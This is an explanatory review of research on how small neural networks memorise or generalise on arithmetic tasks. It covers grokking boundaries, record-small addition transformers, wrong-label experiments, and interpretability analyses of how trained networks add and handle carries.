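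The boundary between immediate generalisation and grokking also depends on how Song and Ye measured it. They put a network size in the immediate regime if even one of its ten runs had no delay. At p = 149, one network did not count as consistently grokking because four of its runs had no delay. Song and Ye also measured training accuracy during each pass, while the network was still changing and dropout had switched off parts of it, but measured accuracy on unseen equations after the pass, with the whole network active. On random labels, measuring training accuracy after the pass as well made memorising look between 2 and 14 times faster. Some of the runs with no delay might therefore show a short one if both accuracies were measured the same way.

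Even so, comparing the two times predicts the pattern well. Ranking the ten primes by the network size at which memorising overtook generalising gave almost the same order as ranking them by the size at which consistent delays began (a rank correlation of 0.988). The delays began in networks about a third smaller than predicted. For modular addition, tested on five primes, they began in networks about 60% smaller than predicted, so the prediction needs a new correction for each task. The prediction is also not fully independent of the result, because the time to generalise and the delay come from the same accuracy curve.

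### A predicted limit near p = 168

A larger prime gives more training equations, so a network of a given size takes longer to memorise them. The network must then be larger before memorising is faster than generalising. But increasing its size speeds up memorising less and less, while it continues to speed up generalising. Beyond some prime, generalising should therefore be faster at every size, and no network should consistently show a delay between memorising and generalising.

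Song and Ye fitted formulas for the two times on the primes up to 139 and extrapolated them to predict the limit at p ≈ 168, with a 95% interval from 149 to 193. When they compared this prediction with runs on larger primes, they found five combinations of prime and size beyond 168 in which all ten seeds had a delay: three at p = 173, one at 181 and one at 191. They found none at 193, 197 or 199.

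The exact limit was therefore wrong, but consistent delays did become rarer and then disappear from the sizes tested. Networks could still memorise first. At p = 197, one network had a delay in eight runs out of ten, and failed the test only because it requires a delay in all ten. The fitted formulas captured the trend better than the reason for it. They predicted that memorising would never overtake generalising at six primes from 173 to 197, but when Song and Ye measured the two times directly, it did so at some size for each prime.

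If delays vanish because there are too many answers to memorise quickly, a smaller training set should bring them back. When Song and Ye trained on less than half of the equations at p = 197, this time with five seeds, consistent delays did return. The delays began at about 760,000 parameters with 40% of the equations, 210,000 with 30%, and 110,000 with 25%. The size at which a network starts to memorise first therefore depends on the amount of training data as well as the task.

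### The smallest networks that learn to add

AdderBoard, the leaderboard for ten-digit addition, began when Papailiopoulos asked two AI coding agents to train the smallest transformer they could with at least 99% accuracy. Claude Code returned a network with 6,080 parameters and Codex returned one with 1,644. Others, many also using AI agents, have since reduced the parameter count much further.

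The rules are meant to ensure that the network itself does the adding. It must use attention and write its answer one digit at a time. The program that runs the network must work equally well for any other task, so it can't line up the digits or keep track of the carry. Entrants may choose the format, including reversed digits. For a trained entry, the parameters must come from a general training method. The test has 10,000 random sums and ten extreme cases, such as the longest possible carry chains.

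The 62-parameter entry on the April 2026 board isn't the smallest trained network. Zarechnev and Claude (2026), in *MicroAdder*, a paper dated March 2026 whose second author is Anthropic's AI model, report one with 57 that got all 10,010 test sums right. Some of the steps on the way down were:

| Trained parameters | Accuracy | Features of the design |
|---|---|---|
| 6,080 | 100% | two layers |
| 1,644 | 99.04% | each pair of digits is one token |
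| 777 | 99.69% | one layer, with training sums in a planned order |
| 311 | 99.999% | products of small matrices replace large ones |
| 62 | 100% | three numbers determine the vectors for all ten digits |
| 57 | 100% | one matrix does three different jobs |

Papailiopoulos notes that several researchers saw accuracy on addition drop sharply below about 800 parameters. Other designs have learned addition with less than a tenth as many, so the drop must have come from the designs and training methods then in use rather than from a minimum size for the task.

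The smallest entries succeed partly because people built useful structure into them. In the 57-parameter network, digits in the same column share a position, as in Cho and colleagues' networks. The network represents the digits 0 to 9 as evenly spaced points on an arc of a circle, which takes three numbers to describe instead of the 20 in a full table. It also writes its answers with the units first. Its success shows that training can find the remaining 57 numbers, but gives little evidence about whether a transformer without this structure could learn addition at a similar size.

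Networks with parameters set by hand are smaller still. The five-parameter network in *Infinity Machine* (October 2026) also starts with the units, and works out each carry from the difference between the sum of a column's digits and the answer digit it has just output. For 128+367, the units add up to 15 and the network outputs 5. The difference is 10, so the tens need a carry. The tens digits add up to 8 and, with the carry, the network outputs 9. The difference is −1, so the hundreds need no carry. The difference is always 9 or 10 when a carry is due and 0 or −1 when it isn't, so a single threshold can separate the two cases. Long carry chains are no harder for this method than short ones, because the previous answer digit already reflects any carry from further back.

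Zarechnev and Claude compared their trained 57-parameter network with hand-built networks of 36 to 40 parameters, and attributed the ratio of about 1.4 to having to find the solution by training. They called 36 to 40 parameters the minimum for representing addition, but the April board already listed a hand-built network with 10. The ratio is 5.7 against that network and 11 against the five-parameter network. These ratios compare the best designs people have found so far, so they don't measure a fixed increase in size that training requires.

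### A better training recipe

Before they reached 57 parameters, Zarechnev and Claude had a 75-parameter version that learned to add with only about one random seed in ten. At first, 30% of its training sums were extra ones with long carries. The training program removed these once the network got more than 90% of digits right.

Using a larger share of carry sums did not work when the program adjusted that share according to accuracy. When accuracy rose, the program removed the carry sums, accuracy fell, the program put them back, and the cycle repeated. The new recipe started with 80% carry sums and reduced the share on a fixed schedule, regardless of accuracy. With this recipe, a 74-parameter version learned to add with every seed tested.

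At the old success rate of 10%, all three seeds would succeed about one time in a thousand, so the change almost certainly helped. But three seeds are too few to show that the new recipe always works, because a recipe that succeeds half the time would succeed on all three one time in eight. For the final 57-parameter network, Zarechnev and Claude list a single seed known to succeed.

A few failed runs can wrongly suggest that a model is too small. Someone who tried the old recipe with three seeds would have had about a 73% chance of seeing all three fail, and might have concluded that 75 parameters are too few to learn addition. But a later model learned it with 74. The earlier failures came from the order and mix of the training sums.

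A design can also fail in one network and work in a smaller one. The networks rescale their internal values at three points. When Zarechnev and Claude used the same scaling numbers at all three points in a 170-parameter network, accuracy fell to 61.5%. Compressing the output of the attention step to the simplest possible form reduced it to 0.08%. Both changes worked in the 74-parameter network, which differed in several other ways. Zarechnev and Claude concluded that they had to retest every earlier assumption at each new size.

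They describe their runs as grokking, using the word more loosely than usual. In a typical run, the network got 50% to 70% of digits right during the first 20,000 steps but almost no complete answers. The share of complete answers it got right then rose from 0% to over 90% within a few thousand steps. They call the early phase memorisation, but this network, like the one with 62 parameters, can store only a few dozen whole answers. Scoring by exact match also makes the change look more sudden than it is. If each of 11 digits is right 70% of the time, independently of the others, only 2% of complete answers are right.

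### What counts as a parameter

The records depend on how parameters are counted. Paradigm's *About the Addition Competition* describes a parallel contest that, like AdderBoard, counts shared parameters once. But the contest also counts parameters that people fixed before training, and most other stored numbers. The 57-parameter network relies on ten more numbers that its designers fixed in advance. If its program stores them as parameters, the network would have at least 67 under Paradigm's rules.

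Hand-built networks raise more serious disputes, because their designers can move information from the parameters into the program. *TinyAdder* acknowledges that its nine-parameter design pushes the rules. It counts repeated values only once and uses a standard function to generate some of the numbers it needs. *Infinity Machine* gives the previous record as six parameters, which it marks as disputed, or ten under strict counting.

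In a more extreme case from the same paper, an AI agent took two and a half minutes to turn the five-parameter design into a "one-parameter" network by rewriting four of the parameters as constants in the program. The network still did exactly the same calculation, and a stricter count that included constants acting as parameters brought the total back to five.

When asking what a network learned, where its parameters came from matters more than how many it has. Training did not have to find the numbers that a person fixed in advance, whether or not the rules count them as parameters. By that standard, the five-parameter network has no learned parameters, while the 57-parameter network has 57, though it had a good deal of help.

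### "Small models generalise, large models memorise"

Barron and White (2025) drew a similar conclusion from an experiment with four held-out sums. The evidence from modular arithmetic and AdderBoard supports only a narrow version of it.

Very small networks often fail to generalise because they don't learn anything well. Of the 17,360 division runs in Song and Ye's full comparison across primes and sizes, 369 failed to reach the accuracy target on either the training equations or the unseen ones within the time allowed. A network that is too small to store sums does not necessarily learn a rule either. The 75-parameter adder could not store a useful number of complete answers, yet it still failed with about nine in ten seeds under the old training recipe.

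The evidence for the claim about large models is weaker. Of the 17,360 runs, which included networks with about ten million parameters, only one fitted its training equations and then failed to generalise before training ended. By Song and Ye's measure, about three quarters of all runs fitted the training equations first and generalised later. Larger networks also needed fewer passes to generalise, but each pass takes more computation, so the total computation was roughly the same.

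These runs used strong weight decay, dropout and half of all the equations, and other settings could change the outcome. With the weakest weight decay, Manir and Rupa's four-layer perceptron fitted its training sums but did not generalise within 400,000 steps. A network of the same size generalised with all three seeds when weight decay was a hundred times stronger, so size alone does not explain lasting memorisation.

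A larger network can store random answers in fewer passes, so it is more likely to fit its training data before it learns the rule. If researchers stop every run when training accuracy reaches 99%, the larger networks will tend to look as if they memorise and the medium-sized ones as if they generalise. Many of those larger networks would also get the unseen answers right if they were trained for a few more passes in Song and Ye's set-up, or tens of thousands more steps in Manir and Rupa's.

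## Random and wrong labels as controls

If the answers in a training set are random, as in 41+70=23 and 41+71=88, a network can reproduce them only by storing them, as in the capacity measurements. Training on random answers therefore shows what memorising looks like in a given network, and researchers can compare this with how the network learns real sums. They also mix wrong answers into otherwise correct data to see how one network handles both.

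### Images with random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes such as dogs and ships, then repeated the training with random labels. One network with 1.65 million parameters reached 100% training accuracy both times. On new pictures it scored 86% after training on the true labels and 10%, no better than guessing, after training on the random ones. Its size and training accuracy were the same in both cases, so neither could explain why it generalised only with the true labels.

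Classical learning theory doesn't explain this either. Its guarantees apply only if the set of functions a network can represent is limited, and they are too weak to be useful for modern networks (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, 2026). A common reply is that training favours the simplest solution that fits the data. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that no theorem connects this kind of simplicity with generalisation, so the connection is an assumption that still needs a defence.

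The experiment shows that networks can memorise, but not that they do so when trained on real data. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) used the behaviour of networks on random data as a working definition of memorising and looked for differences on real data. They trained a network 100 times, each from a different starting point and for a single pass through the data. The network classified some real images correctly in almost every run and others in almost none, which suggests that some images fit patterns that are easy to learn. With random data, the examples differed much less in difficulty. When only some of the labels were random, accuracy on new images peaked before the network had fitted its training labels, apparently because it learned general patterns before it memorised the random labels.

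When labels are random, no rule links them to the inputs, but a network can still learn something about the inputs. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that training networks on randomly labelled images helped their later learning from new images under some conditions and hurt it under others.

### Random answers to binary sums

Maltoni and Ferrara ran the control on binary addition. They kept the 12,288 training questions and replaced every answer with eight random bits. After 1,000 passes through the data, the network reproduced 87.8% of these answers exactly, averaged over five runs. The same kind of network, trained on true sums, learned addition in fewer than 50 passes and reached 95% accuracy on unseen sums after 39.

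If the network had learned addition by storing each answer separately, the true sums should have taken about as long to learn as the random answers. They took less than a twentieth as long, so the network must have used some pattern in them. Lack of room doesn't explain the slow progress on the random answers, which contain 98,304 bits, or about 0.14 bits for each of the network's 701,000 parameters. Other transformers have stored between 0.5 and 3.6 bits per parameter.

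This evidence is indirect because it comes from comparing separate runs on different data. The comparison suggests that the network did not store the true sums one by one, but it doesn't show what the network did instead. Even a pattern much weaker than addition would speed up learning, such as the fact that the last bit of the answer depends only on the last bit of each number. The network's 100% accuracy on unseen sums is stronger evidence that it generalised.

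The size of the gap also depends on the training settings. Maltoni and Ferrara trained their network with dropout, which may account for part of the twentyfold gap. Arpit and colleagues found that dropout can make random labels harder to fit without reducing accuracy on real images. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, random labels lengthened training by only a small factor. Repeating the binary control without dropout would show how much of the gap remains.

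A stricter control would be to shuffle the true answers among the questions, which keeps each answer as common as before. Here it would make little difference, since the true sums have about 7.7 bits of entropy each and the random answers have 8.

### Two thousand wrong sums

Mixing wrong answers into correct data has an advantage over a separate control run, because the rule and the training label give different answers for a mislabelled sum. The network's output for that sum shows which one it has followed.

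In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained a four-layer transformer on 40,000 sums of two numbers between 1000 and 4999, and gave 5% of them wrong answers. Each wrong answer differed from the correct one in every digit. For example, one training example was 3012+2473=7143 instead of 5485. They mainly scored the first digit of the answer.

By step 4,000, the network gave the correct first digit for nearly all of the 2,000 mislabelled sums, although its training data contained only wrong answers to them. After step 5,000, it began to give those wrong answers instead. By the end of training, at step 12,000, it reproduced nearly all of them and still got nearly all unseen sums right.

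The correct answers remained partly readable inside the network. Du and colleagues applied the network's output stage to the values in its intermediate layers, a technique called the logit lens. One layer before the last, this gave the correct first digit for about 50% of the mislabelled sums and the wrong one for about 10%. At the last layer, the figures were about 0% and 100%.

The 50% is weaker evidence than it seems. A carry reaches the thousands column in half of these sums, so a layer that added the thousands digits and ignored the carry would also get about half of the first digits right. Another test gives stronger evidence that the network could still add these numbers. When Du and colleagues supplied the correct first digit of a mislabelled sum, the network completed the rest of the correct answer almost perfectly. In the example above, it would continue "3012+2473=5" with 485.

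Du and colleagues also compared the final network with a copy saved at step 1,000, before it had memorised the wrong answers. One neuron was active mainly for sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000. The training data gave the answer to 3536+4028 as 6108 instead of 7564. On this problem, the neuron's activation was 2.07 in the early copy and 0.18 in the final network, though its overall pattern had changed little. When they put neuron activations from the early copy into the upper layers of the final network, it became much worse at reproducing the wrong answers but could still add unseen numbers. The network had stored the wrong answers largely as small exceptions within a working method of addition.

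### Changing how much the network memorises

In *To grok or not to grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) used far more wrong labels. They trained a two-layer network with 500 hidden neurons on half of the addition table modulo 97, with 35% of the training answers replaced by random numbers. They varied the weight decay.

| Weight decay | Wrong training answers | Unseen sums |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | nearly all memorised | nearly all right |
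| 5 | some memorised | nearly all right |
| 15 | almost none memorised | nearly all right |
| 20 | almost none memorised | nearly all right at first, later no better than guessing |

With a weight decay of 15, training accuracy was about 65%. The network gave the true sum for the mislabelled examples, and these answers counted as errors. A low training score can therefore mean that a network has learned the rule without fitting the wrong labels.

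With weight decay set to 0, 5 or 15, the network's output on mislabelled sums had two peaks, one at the wrong label and one at the true sum. Raising the weight decay lowered the peak at the wrong label relative to the one at the true sum. Even the network that memorised nearly all the wrong labels gave the true sums a raised score.

In the network without weight decay, Doshi and colleagues could largely separate the rule from the memorised answers. In modular addition, the weights of neurons that contribute to the rule rise and fall in a regular wave as the input number increases. Removing the least wave-like neurons first lowered accuracy on the wrong labels but left accuracy on unseen sums high. Removing the most wave-like neurons first had the opposite effect.

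A network with other settings may need weight decay to learn the rule at all. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) trained a two-layer network on modular addition with 10% wrong labels. Without weight decay, the network memorised all its training data and got practically no unseen sums right. With a weight decay of 0.0001, it reproduced nearly all its training labels, including the wrong ones, and got nearly all unseen sums right. With 0.0005, it no longer reproduced the wrong labels but still generalised. Wang and colleagues used a different loss function from the one in Doshi and colleagues' main experiments. Doshi and colleagues had found that networks trained with the loss Wang and colleagues used depended much more on weight decay or dropout.

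### Wider networks and double descent

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, studied how a network's size affects what it learns from unreliable data. They trained two-layer networks with 17 to 4,097 hidden neurons on half of the addition table modulo 113, with wrong answers for up to 80% of the training sums.

Accuracy on unseen sums fell as the network approached the width at which it could just fit every training label, including the wrong ones, and generally rose again beyond that width. Researchers call this double descent because the error falls, rises and then falls again. Liu and Lu suggest that a network with little spare capacity cannot both learn the rule and store the exceptions, while a wider one can. Stronger weight decay moved the turning point to larger widths, which fits this explanation. They used a single random seed by default, but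 saw the same pattern with several training methods and amounts of data.

This is further evidence against the claim that small models generalise and large ones memorise. Past the turning point, all the networks memorised the wrong labels, and the wider ones also got more unseen sums right. With two other activation functions (the formulas that neurons apply to their inputs), however, this improvement levelled off below 100% accuracy.

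The design of a network can also prevent it from memorising. If a network uses the same weights for both input numbers, it can't store different wrong answers for 41+70 and 70+41. In Liu and Lu's experiments, such a network never fitted all the random labels, and its accuracy on unseen sums varied irregularly with width. When they gave both orders the same wrong answer, it memorised the labels and the usual improvement with width returned.

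### Which comes first

Du and colleagues' network learned to add before it memorised the wrong answers. Liu and Lu report that their networks fitted wrong labels before correct ones. The conflict is indirect, because Liu and Lu compared two groups of training labels while the networks were memorising both. Accuracy on unseen sums rose substantially only later, as in grokking, so the two papers still differ on whether a network learns the rule before or after it memorises. Doshi and colleagues saw a third sequence when they used weight decay, in which the network memorised everything, then generalised, then forgot the wrong answers.

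| | Du and colleagues | Liu and Lu |
|---|---|---|
| Task | four-digit addition | addition modulo 113 |
| Network | four-layer transformer | two layers, no attention |
| Wrong labels | 2% to 10% | up to 80% |
| Examples in each update | 2,048 out of 40,000 | all of about 6,400 |
| Share of possible sums in training | 0.25% | 50% |
| Main score | first digit | whole answer |

The share of wrong labels doesn't explain the disagreement. Liu and Lu found that wrong labels had a larger lead when there were fewer of them, so the lead should have been especially clear with 5% wrong labels.

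Liu and Lu attribute the lead to training on all the examples at once. Early in training, wrong and correct labels pull the parameters in partly conflicting directions, and each wrong example benefits more from the combined update. This advantage builds up when every update includes all the examples. With small batches, each update includes different wrong labels, so a change that helps the network memorise some of them generally doesn't help it memorise others. Doshi and colleagues also found that smaller batches made networks more likely to ignore wrong labels and follow the rule.

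Liu and Lu looked for the same effect in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with 5% of the labels wrong. After one pass through the data, the network matched 10.87% of the wrong labels and 2.86% of the correct ones. Chance could explain this difference, so it doesn't show that the network had memorised anything. The network gave a wrong digit for about 97% of the images, and each image has nine possible wrong digits. If the wrong labels were random, it would match about 97/9, or 10.8%, of them by chance. The result on modular addition doesn't have this problem, because there the networks went on to fit all the wrong labels.

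The task may matter more than the batch size. Wang and colleagues point out that in modular addition, knowing only one of the two numbers gives no information about the answer. In the addition table's row for 41, for example, every answer appears exactly once. Random wrong answers sometimes repeat within a row, which gives the network an easy first step in fitting them. In four-digit addition, the correct answers also offer easy first steps. For example, if one number starts with 4, the answer must be at least 5,000. Song and Ye's results also suggest that the task matters, because their larger networks often memorised modular sums before generalising, even though they trained in batches and had no wrong labels.

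No experiment has yet separated these explanations. A direct test would train the same transformer on both tasks with 5% wrong labels, once with small batches and once with all the examples in every update, and score whole answers. If batch size is the cause, whether the network memorises or learns the rule first should change with batch size on both tasks. If the task is the cause, the network should memorise first on modular addition and learn the rule first on ordinary addition, whatever the batch size.

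### A rule hidden behind wrong answers

With 80% wrong labels, Liu and Lu's networks did poorly on unseen sums, even though the correct labels still formed a clear pattern in the training data. About 56 training sums share each true answer. Around 11 of them keep the right label, and the other 45 are spread over 112 wrong answers, so each wrong answer appears less than once among them on average.

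To test whether the networks had learned this pattern, Liu and Lu filtered the networks' weights. Each hidden neuron has three lists of 113 weights, one for the first number, one for the second and one for the answer. Any such list can be written as a sum of waves with different frequencies. Liu and Lu found the frequency of the strongest wave in the answer list and deleted every other frequency from all three lists. The filtered network got nearly all unseen sums right, even when 80% of the training labels were wrong. A network built from the deleted waves still reproduced many of the wrong labels but got few unseen sums right.

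*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (Swaroop, 2026) found much the same with 15 random seeds. Networks trained on addition modulo 97 with 30% wrong labels got only 0.40% of unseen sums right, which is worse than guessing. Swaroop then replaced each neuron's weights with perfectly regular waves, keeping only the frequency and position of its strongest waves. Average accuracy on unseen sums rose to 95.8%.

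Both methods use the researchers' prior knowledge that a network can do modular addition with waves, so the regular waves might themselves supply the rule. Swaroop tested this by applying the same replacement to random weights, and concluded that the method does not create the accuracy by itself. The trained weights must have contained information about the rule, even though the networks' own answers to unseen sums were almost all wrong.

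The rule is much harder to extract without this knowledge. Liu and Lu also tried keeping only the neurons that could affect the output most, which doesn't require knowing what the rule looks like. This improved accuracy much less than filtering did. They conclude that many neurons contribute to both the rule and the memorised answers, so the clear division that Doshi and colleagues found doesn't hold for every network.

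Liu and Lu also filtered the output layer of a transformer that had memorised all its wrong labels, keeping only the 20 strongest frequencies. Its accuracy on the wrong labels fell from 100% to 36.8%, and its accuracy on unseen sums rose from 76.8% to 87.8%.

A network can therefore memorise answers and also learn a rule, so evidence that it has memorised its training data doesn't show that it failed to learn a rule. A held-out test was enough to reveal the rule in Du and colleagues' network, but Swaroop's network scored near zero on the same test and revealed its rule only after its weights were changed.

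## Looking inside the trained network

A held-out test checks only a sample of a network's answers. If researchers can also find out how the network arrives at its answers, they can predict what it will answer for sums that nobody has tested, including those it will get wrong. Researchers relied on earlier work of this kind on modular addition when they used wave-filtering to recover a hidden rule from networks trained on wrong labels.

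### Adding by turning round a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the addition table modulo 113. The network fitted its training sums early and generalised after about 10,000 steps. The researchers then studied its weights closely.

The trained network's method is easier to follow modulo 7. The numbers 0 to 6 are spaced evenly round a circle, about 51.4° apart, so 5 is at 257.1° and 4 is at 205.7°. These angles add up to 462.9°, which is a full turn plus 102.9°, the position of 2. This is the right answer, since 5 + 4 = 9, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7.

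The network holds each angle as a cosine and a sine, and combines them with two identities from trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

The cosine and sine are −0.223 and −0.975 for 5, and −0.901 and −0.434 for 4. The cosine of the sum of the two angles is therefore 0.201 − 0.423 = −0.222, and the sine is 0.878 + 0.097 = 0.975. The angle with this cosine and sine is 102.9°.

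The network then gives each possible answer a score, which is the cosine of the angle between that answer and the total. The right answer scores 1, but its neighbours on the circle score 0.62. With 113 numbers on the circle, the neighbours would score 0.998, so a small error could change the answer. The network avoids this by using several circles, each with a different step between consecutive numbers, and adding up the scores. For 5 + 4 modulo 7, three circles give these scores:

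| Step between consecutive numbers | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51.4° | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| 102.9° | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 154.3° | 0.62 | −0.90 | 1.00 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Total | −0.50 | −0.50 | 3.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

Each row is a wave, and the waves all peak together only at the right answer. Nanda and colleagues' network used five main frequencies, one for each of five circles. If all five have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores more than about 2.6.

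### Removing the waves

The network might not use the waves found in its weights, so Nanda and colleagues removed parts of the computation and measured the effect, a method called ablation. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output scores raised the loss considerably. Keeping only these five lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest of the output was slightly harmful noise.

They also found ten directions in the activity of the network's 512 neurons, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Keeping only these ten halved the loss, while deleting them and keeping the rest raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers the same probability.

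Two of these ablations also serve as progress measures, which track the circuit as it forms during training. The restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies are kept, so it falls as the circle method improves. The excluded loss is the loss on the training sums when only those frequencies are removed, so it rises as the network relies more on the circle method for those sums.

For the first 1,400 steps, the network memorised its training sums and did not use the five frequencies. Between steps 1,400 and 9,400, the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall, but the ordinary loss on unseen sums stayed high. Performance on unseen sums improved suddenly after step 9,400, while weight decay was removing what remained of the memorised answers. Testing the network on unseen sums at step 5,000 would therefore not have shown that a rule was already forming.

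Someone who stopped the run at step 5,000 could not have calculated these measures either, because they depend on knowing which frequencies the finished network uses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, notes that researchers typically derive progress measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues also say they have no general way to predict when the sudden improvement will come.

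### Other methods for the same table

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that networks can learn the same table in different ways. They call the method described above the Clock, and they found another, the Pizza, in a transformer whose attention gave every position the same fixed weight.

The Pizza also starts with numbers on a circle, but it takes the point halfway between the two numbers. Modulo 7, the pairs 1+1, 4+5, 0+2 and 3+6 all give 2, and their midpoints all lie on one line through the centre of the circle. Each possible answer has its own line, so the network can find the answer from the line the midpoint is on.

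All the lines cross at the centre, so a midpoint close to the centre is hard to assign to one of them. On a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of 4 and 5 is 0.90 from the centre, while the midpoint of 3 and 6 is only 0.22 from it. A Pizza network's output should therefore have lower confidence for 3+6 than for 4+5, whereas a Clock network's output should not show this difference.

Zhong and colleagues tested this modulo 59 by reducing each network to a single circle. The Pizza network's accuracy fell to 32.8% overall and to zero for certain differences between the two numbers. The Clock network's accuracy did not depend on the difference. The full Pizza network largely avoids the problem by combining several circles, since two numbers on opposite sides of one circle can be close together on another.

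The Clock has to multiply values from the two numbers, which attention makes possible. The Pizza needs only something like an absolute value, which ordinary neurons can easily compute. When Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention, the networks switched sharply from one method to the other. Both methods can reach 100% accuracy on unseen sums, so accuracy alone is not enough to tell which one a network uses. Only 34% of their one-layer transformers met their strict criterion for arranging numbers in circles, and no more than 12% of the deeper ones did. Zhong and colleagues left the other methods for later study.

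Researchers can also miss structure by looking for it in the wrong form. Earlier studies of modular multiplication reported that networks used all frequencies rather than a small set. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, got the same result modulo 113 with the numbers in their usual order, but found four clear frequencies after reordering the numbers by their exponents when written as powers of 3.

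Modulo 7, for example, 4 is 3⁴ and 5 is 3⁵. Their product is 3⁹, which equals 3³, or 6, because the powers repeat every six steps. A network can therefore multiply numbers by using the Clock to add their exponents. When the numbers were in their usual order, none of the 512 neurons followed a single frequency closely. When they were ordered by exponent, 496 neurons in the same network did, so the apparent lack of structure came from the choice of order.

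### How small adders handle carries

A transformer that writes the leading digit first can't work from right to left, as the school method does. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, studied how a one-layer transformer adds five-digit numbers in this order. In their account, it computes a middle digit of the answer from three columns:

- the sum of the two digits in the column itself, ignoring tens
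- whether the next column to the right adds up to less than 9, exactly 9, or more
- whether the column after that adds up to 10 or more

This gives 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 combinations. Quirke and Barez suggest that the network stores the output digit for each one, but they did not confirm this by experiment.

The method works for 45+55=100, where a carry from the units passes through the tens. It fails for 445+555=1000, where the carry has to pass through both the tens and the hundreds, because the thousands digit depends on the units, three columns away. Quirke and Barez used their analysis to predict errors on such sums, and then found them.

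The failure rate also fits this account. In random five-digit sums, a carry passes through two or more further columns with probability 3 × 0.45 × 0.1², or 1.35%. Quirke and colleagues later trained a network of the same kind, which got 1.26% of a million test sums wrong. They describe a more severe fault, in which errors occur as soon as a carry passes through one further column. But that would affect about 17% of random sums, so if their test sums were random, the earlier account fits better.

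Training the one-layer network on more sums with long carries made it learn faster but did not remove the errors. Using four or five attention heads instead of three did not help either. The smallest design that solved the problem had two layers with three heads each. A held-out test would have shown that the original network made mistakes, but not that it needed another layer.

In the larger networks, Quirke and colleagues found a method that handles carries of any length within the trained size. It puts each column into one of three classes. A column that adds up to 10 or more produces a carry, and one that adds up to 8 or less does not. A column that adds up to 9 produces a carry only if it receives one.

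In 555+448, the hundreds and the tens each add up to 9, so both are undecided. The units add up to 13 and produce a carry. The network combines these classes from left to right. Combining the two undecided classes gives undecided, and combining that with the carry from the units gives a carry. The answer, 1003, must therefore begin with 1, and the network can write this digit before the others.

Quirke and colleagues trained 46 models to add, subtract or do both, and 29 of them made fewer than about ten errors in a million. An automated search found the parts needed for this method in all 27 of the accurate models that could add. The models differed in which attention heads did which job and in how many spare copies they had.

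The search looked for parts the researchers had already specified, so its results would be more convincing if the same search failed in the inaccurate models. The experiments on four of the models are stronger evidence. When Quirke and colleagues replaced the internal signal for one carry with the signal from another sum, only the answer digit that depended on that carry changed. In a separate test on a five-digit model, they kept 48 of its 152 components and replaced the others with their average values. The model retained 94% of its accuracy, but it retained none when they kept 48 randomly chosen components instead.

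Kruthoff found a similar division of labour in two-layer networks trained on three-digit sums. With the last block of neurons ablated, the networks got digits that needed a carry right at most 14% of the time, and nearly all the wrong digits were exactly one too low. They still got digits in sums without carries right at least 90% of the time. That block therefore adds the carried one, while the rest of the network adds the digits and determines where carries are needed.

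Other networks also tend to fail on carries. *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (2023) tested transformers on 20-digit sums, which were longer than those in training. Almost all the errors came in sums with at least three carries, including two in a row. Most wrong answers had only a few wrong digits, mainly at the front.

### Learning the leading digit first

*Shattered Compositionality* (Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues, 2026) reports the error rate for each digit of the answer as transformers with 10.6 million parameters were trained to add four numbers below 1,000. The networks learned the thousands digit first, then the hundreds, the tens and finally the units, which is the reverse of the order used in the school method. They learned the digits in this order even when they had to write the units first.

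Zhao and colleagues' explanation is that networks first learn whatever is easiest to predict from individual input digits. If one of the four numbers starts with 9, the sum is likely to be large, which helps predict its thousands digit. By contrast, the units digit of one number, or even of three, gives no information about the units digit of the sum. But if the units column produces no carry, a 7 in that column means the sum's units digit is at least 7. Partial information about the carries can therefore make the lower digits easier to learn.

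To test this, Zhao and colleagues replaced the thousands digit in the training answers with a random digit from 0 to 3. The networks then failed to learn any of the lower digits, even after hundreds of thousands of steps. The random labels might have disrupted training in some other way, so the researchers also kept the correct answers but gave the network no training signal for the thousands digit. Accuracy on the lower digits again stayed near chance.

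These networks learned faster with the answers in the usual order, whereas Lee and colleagues' network learned from fewer sums when the answers' digits were reversed. The number of addends may explain the difference. The units column has 100 combinations of digits when adding two numbers but 10,000 when adding four, so writing the units first helps less. The order in which a network learns the digits doesn't show how the trained network computes them, because a network may start with a rough estimate of the leading digit and later learn an exact method.

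### Columns or values?

Maltoni and Ferrara propose that their binary adder converts the digits into an internal representation of the numbers' values, estimates the value of the sum as a regression model would, and converts the result back into digits, rather than working with columns and carries. The network's errors on the withheld block of the addition table support this. Its accuracy there was 93.7%, and that of a second transformer design was 82.0%.

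Another test measured the distance between the network's internal vectors for each pair of the 128 sums of a number and itself. In the third of the six layers that produce the answer, these distances correlated more strongly with the differences in value (0.89) than with the differences in digits (0.61). In the last layer, the correlations were 0.45 for value and 0.96 for digits. This fits a network that works with values in the middle and returns to digits at the end.

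But these sums leave out the cases where the two accounts differ most. Each one adds a number to itself, which in binary moves the digits one place to the left. The two digits in each column are always the same, and a carry can pass through a column only when one digit is 1 and the other is 0. The correlations therefore don't show how the network handles a carry chain.

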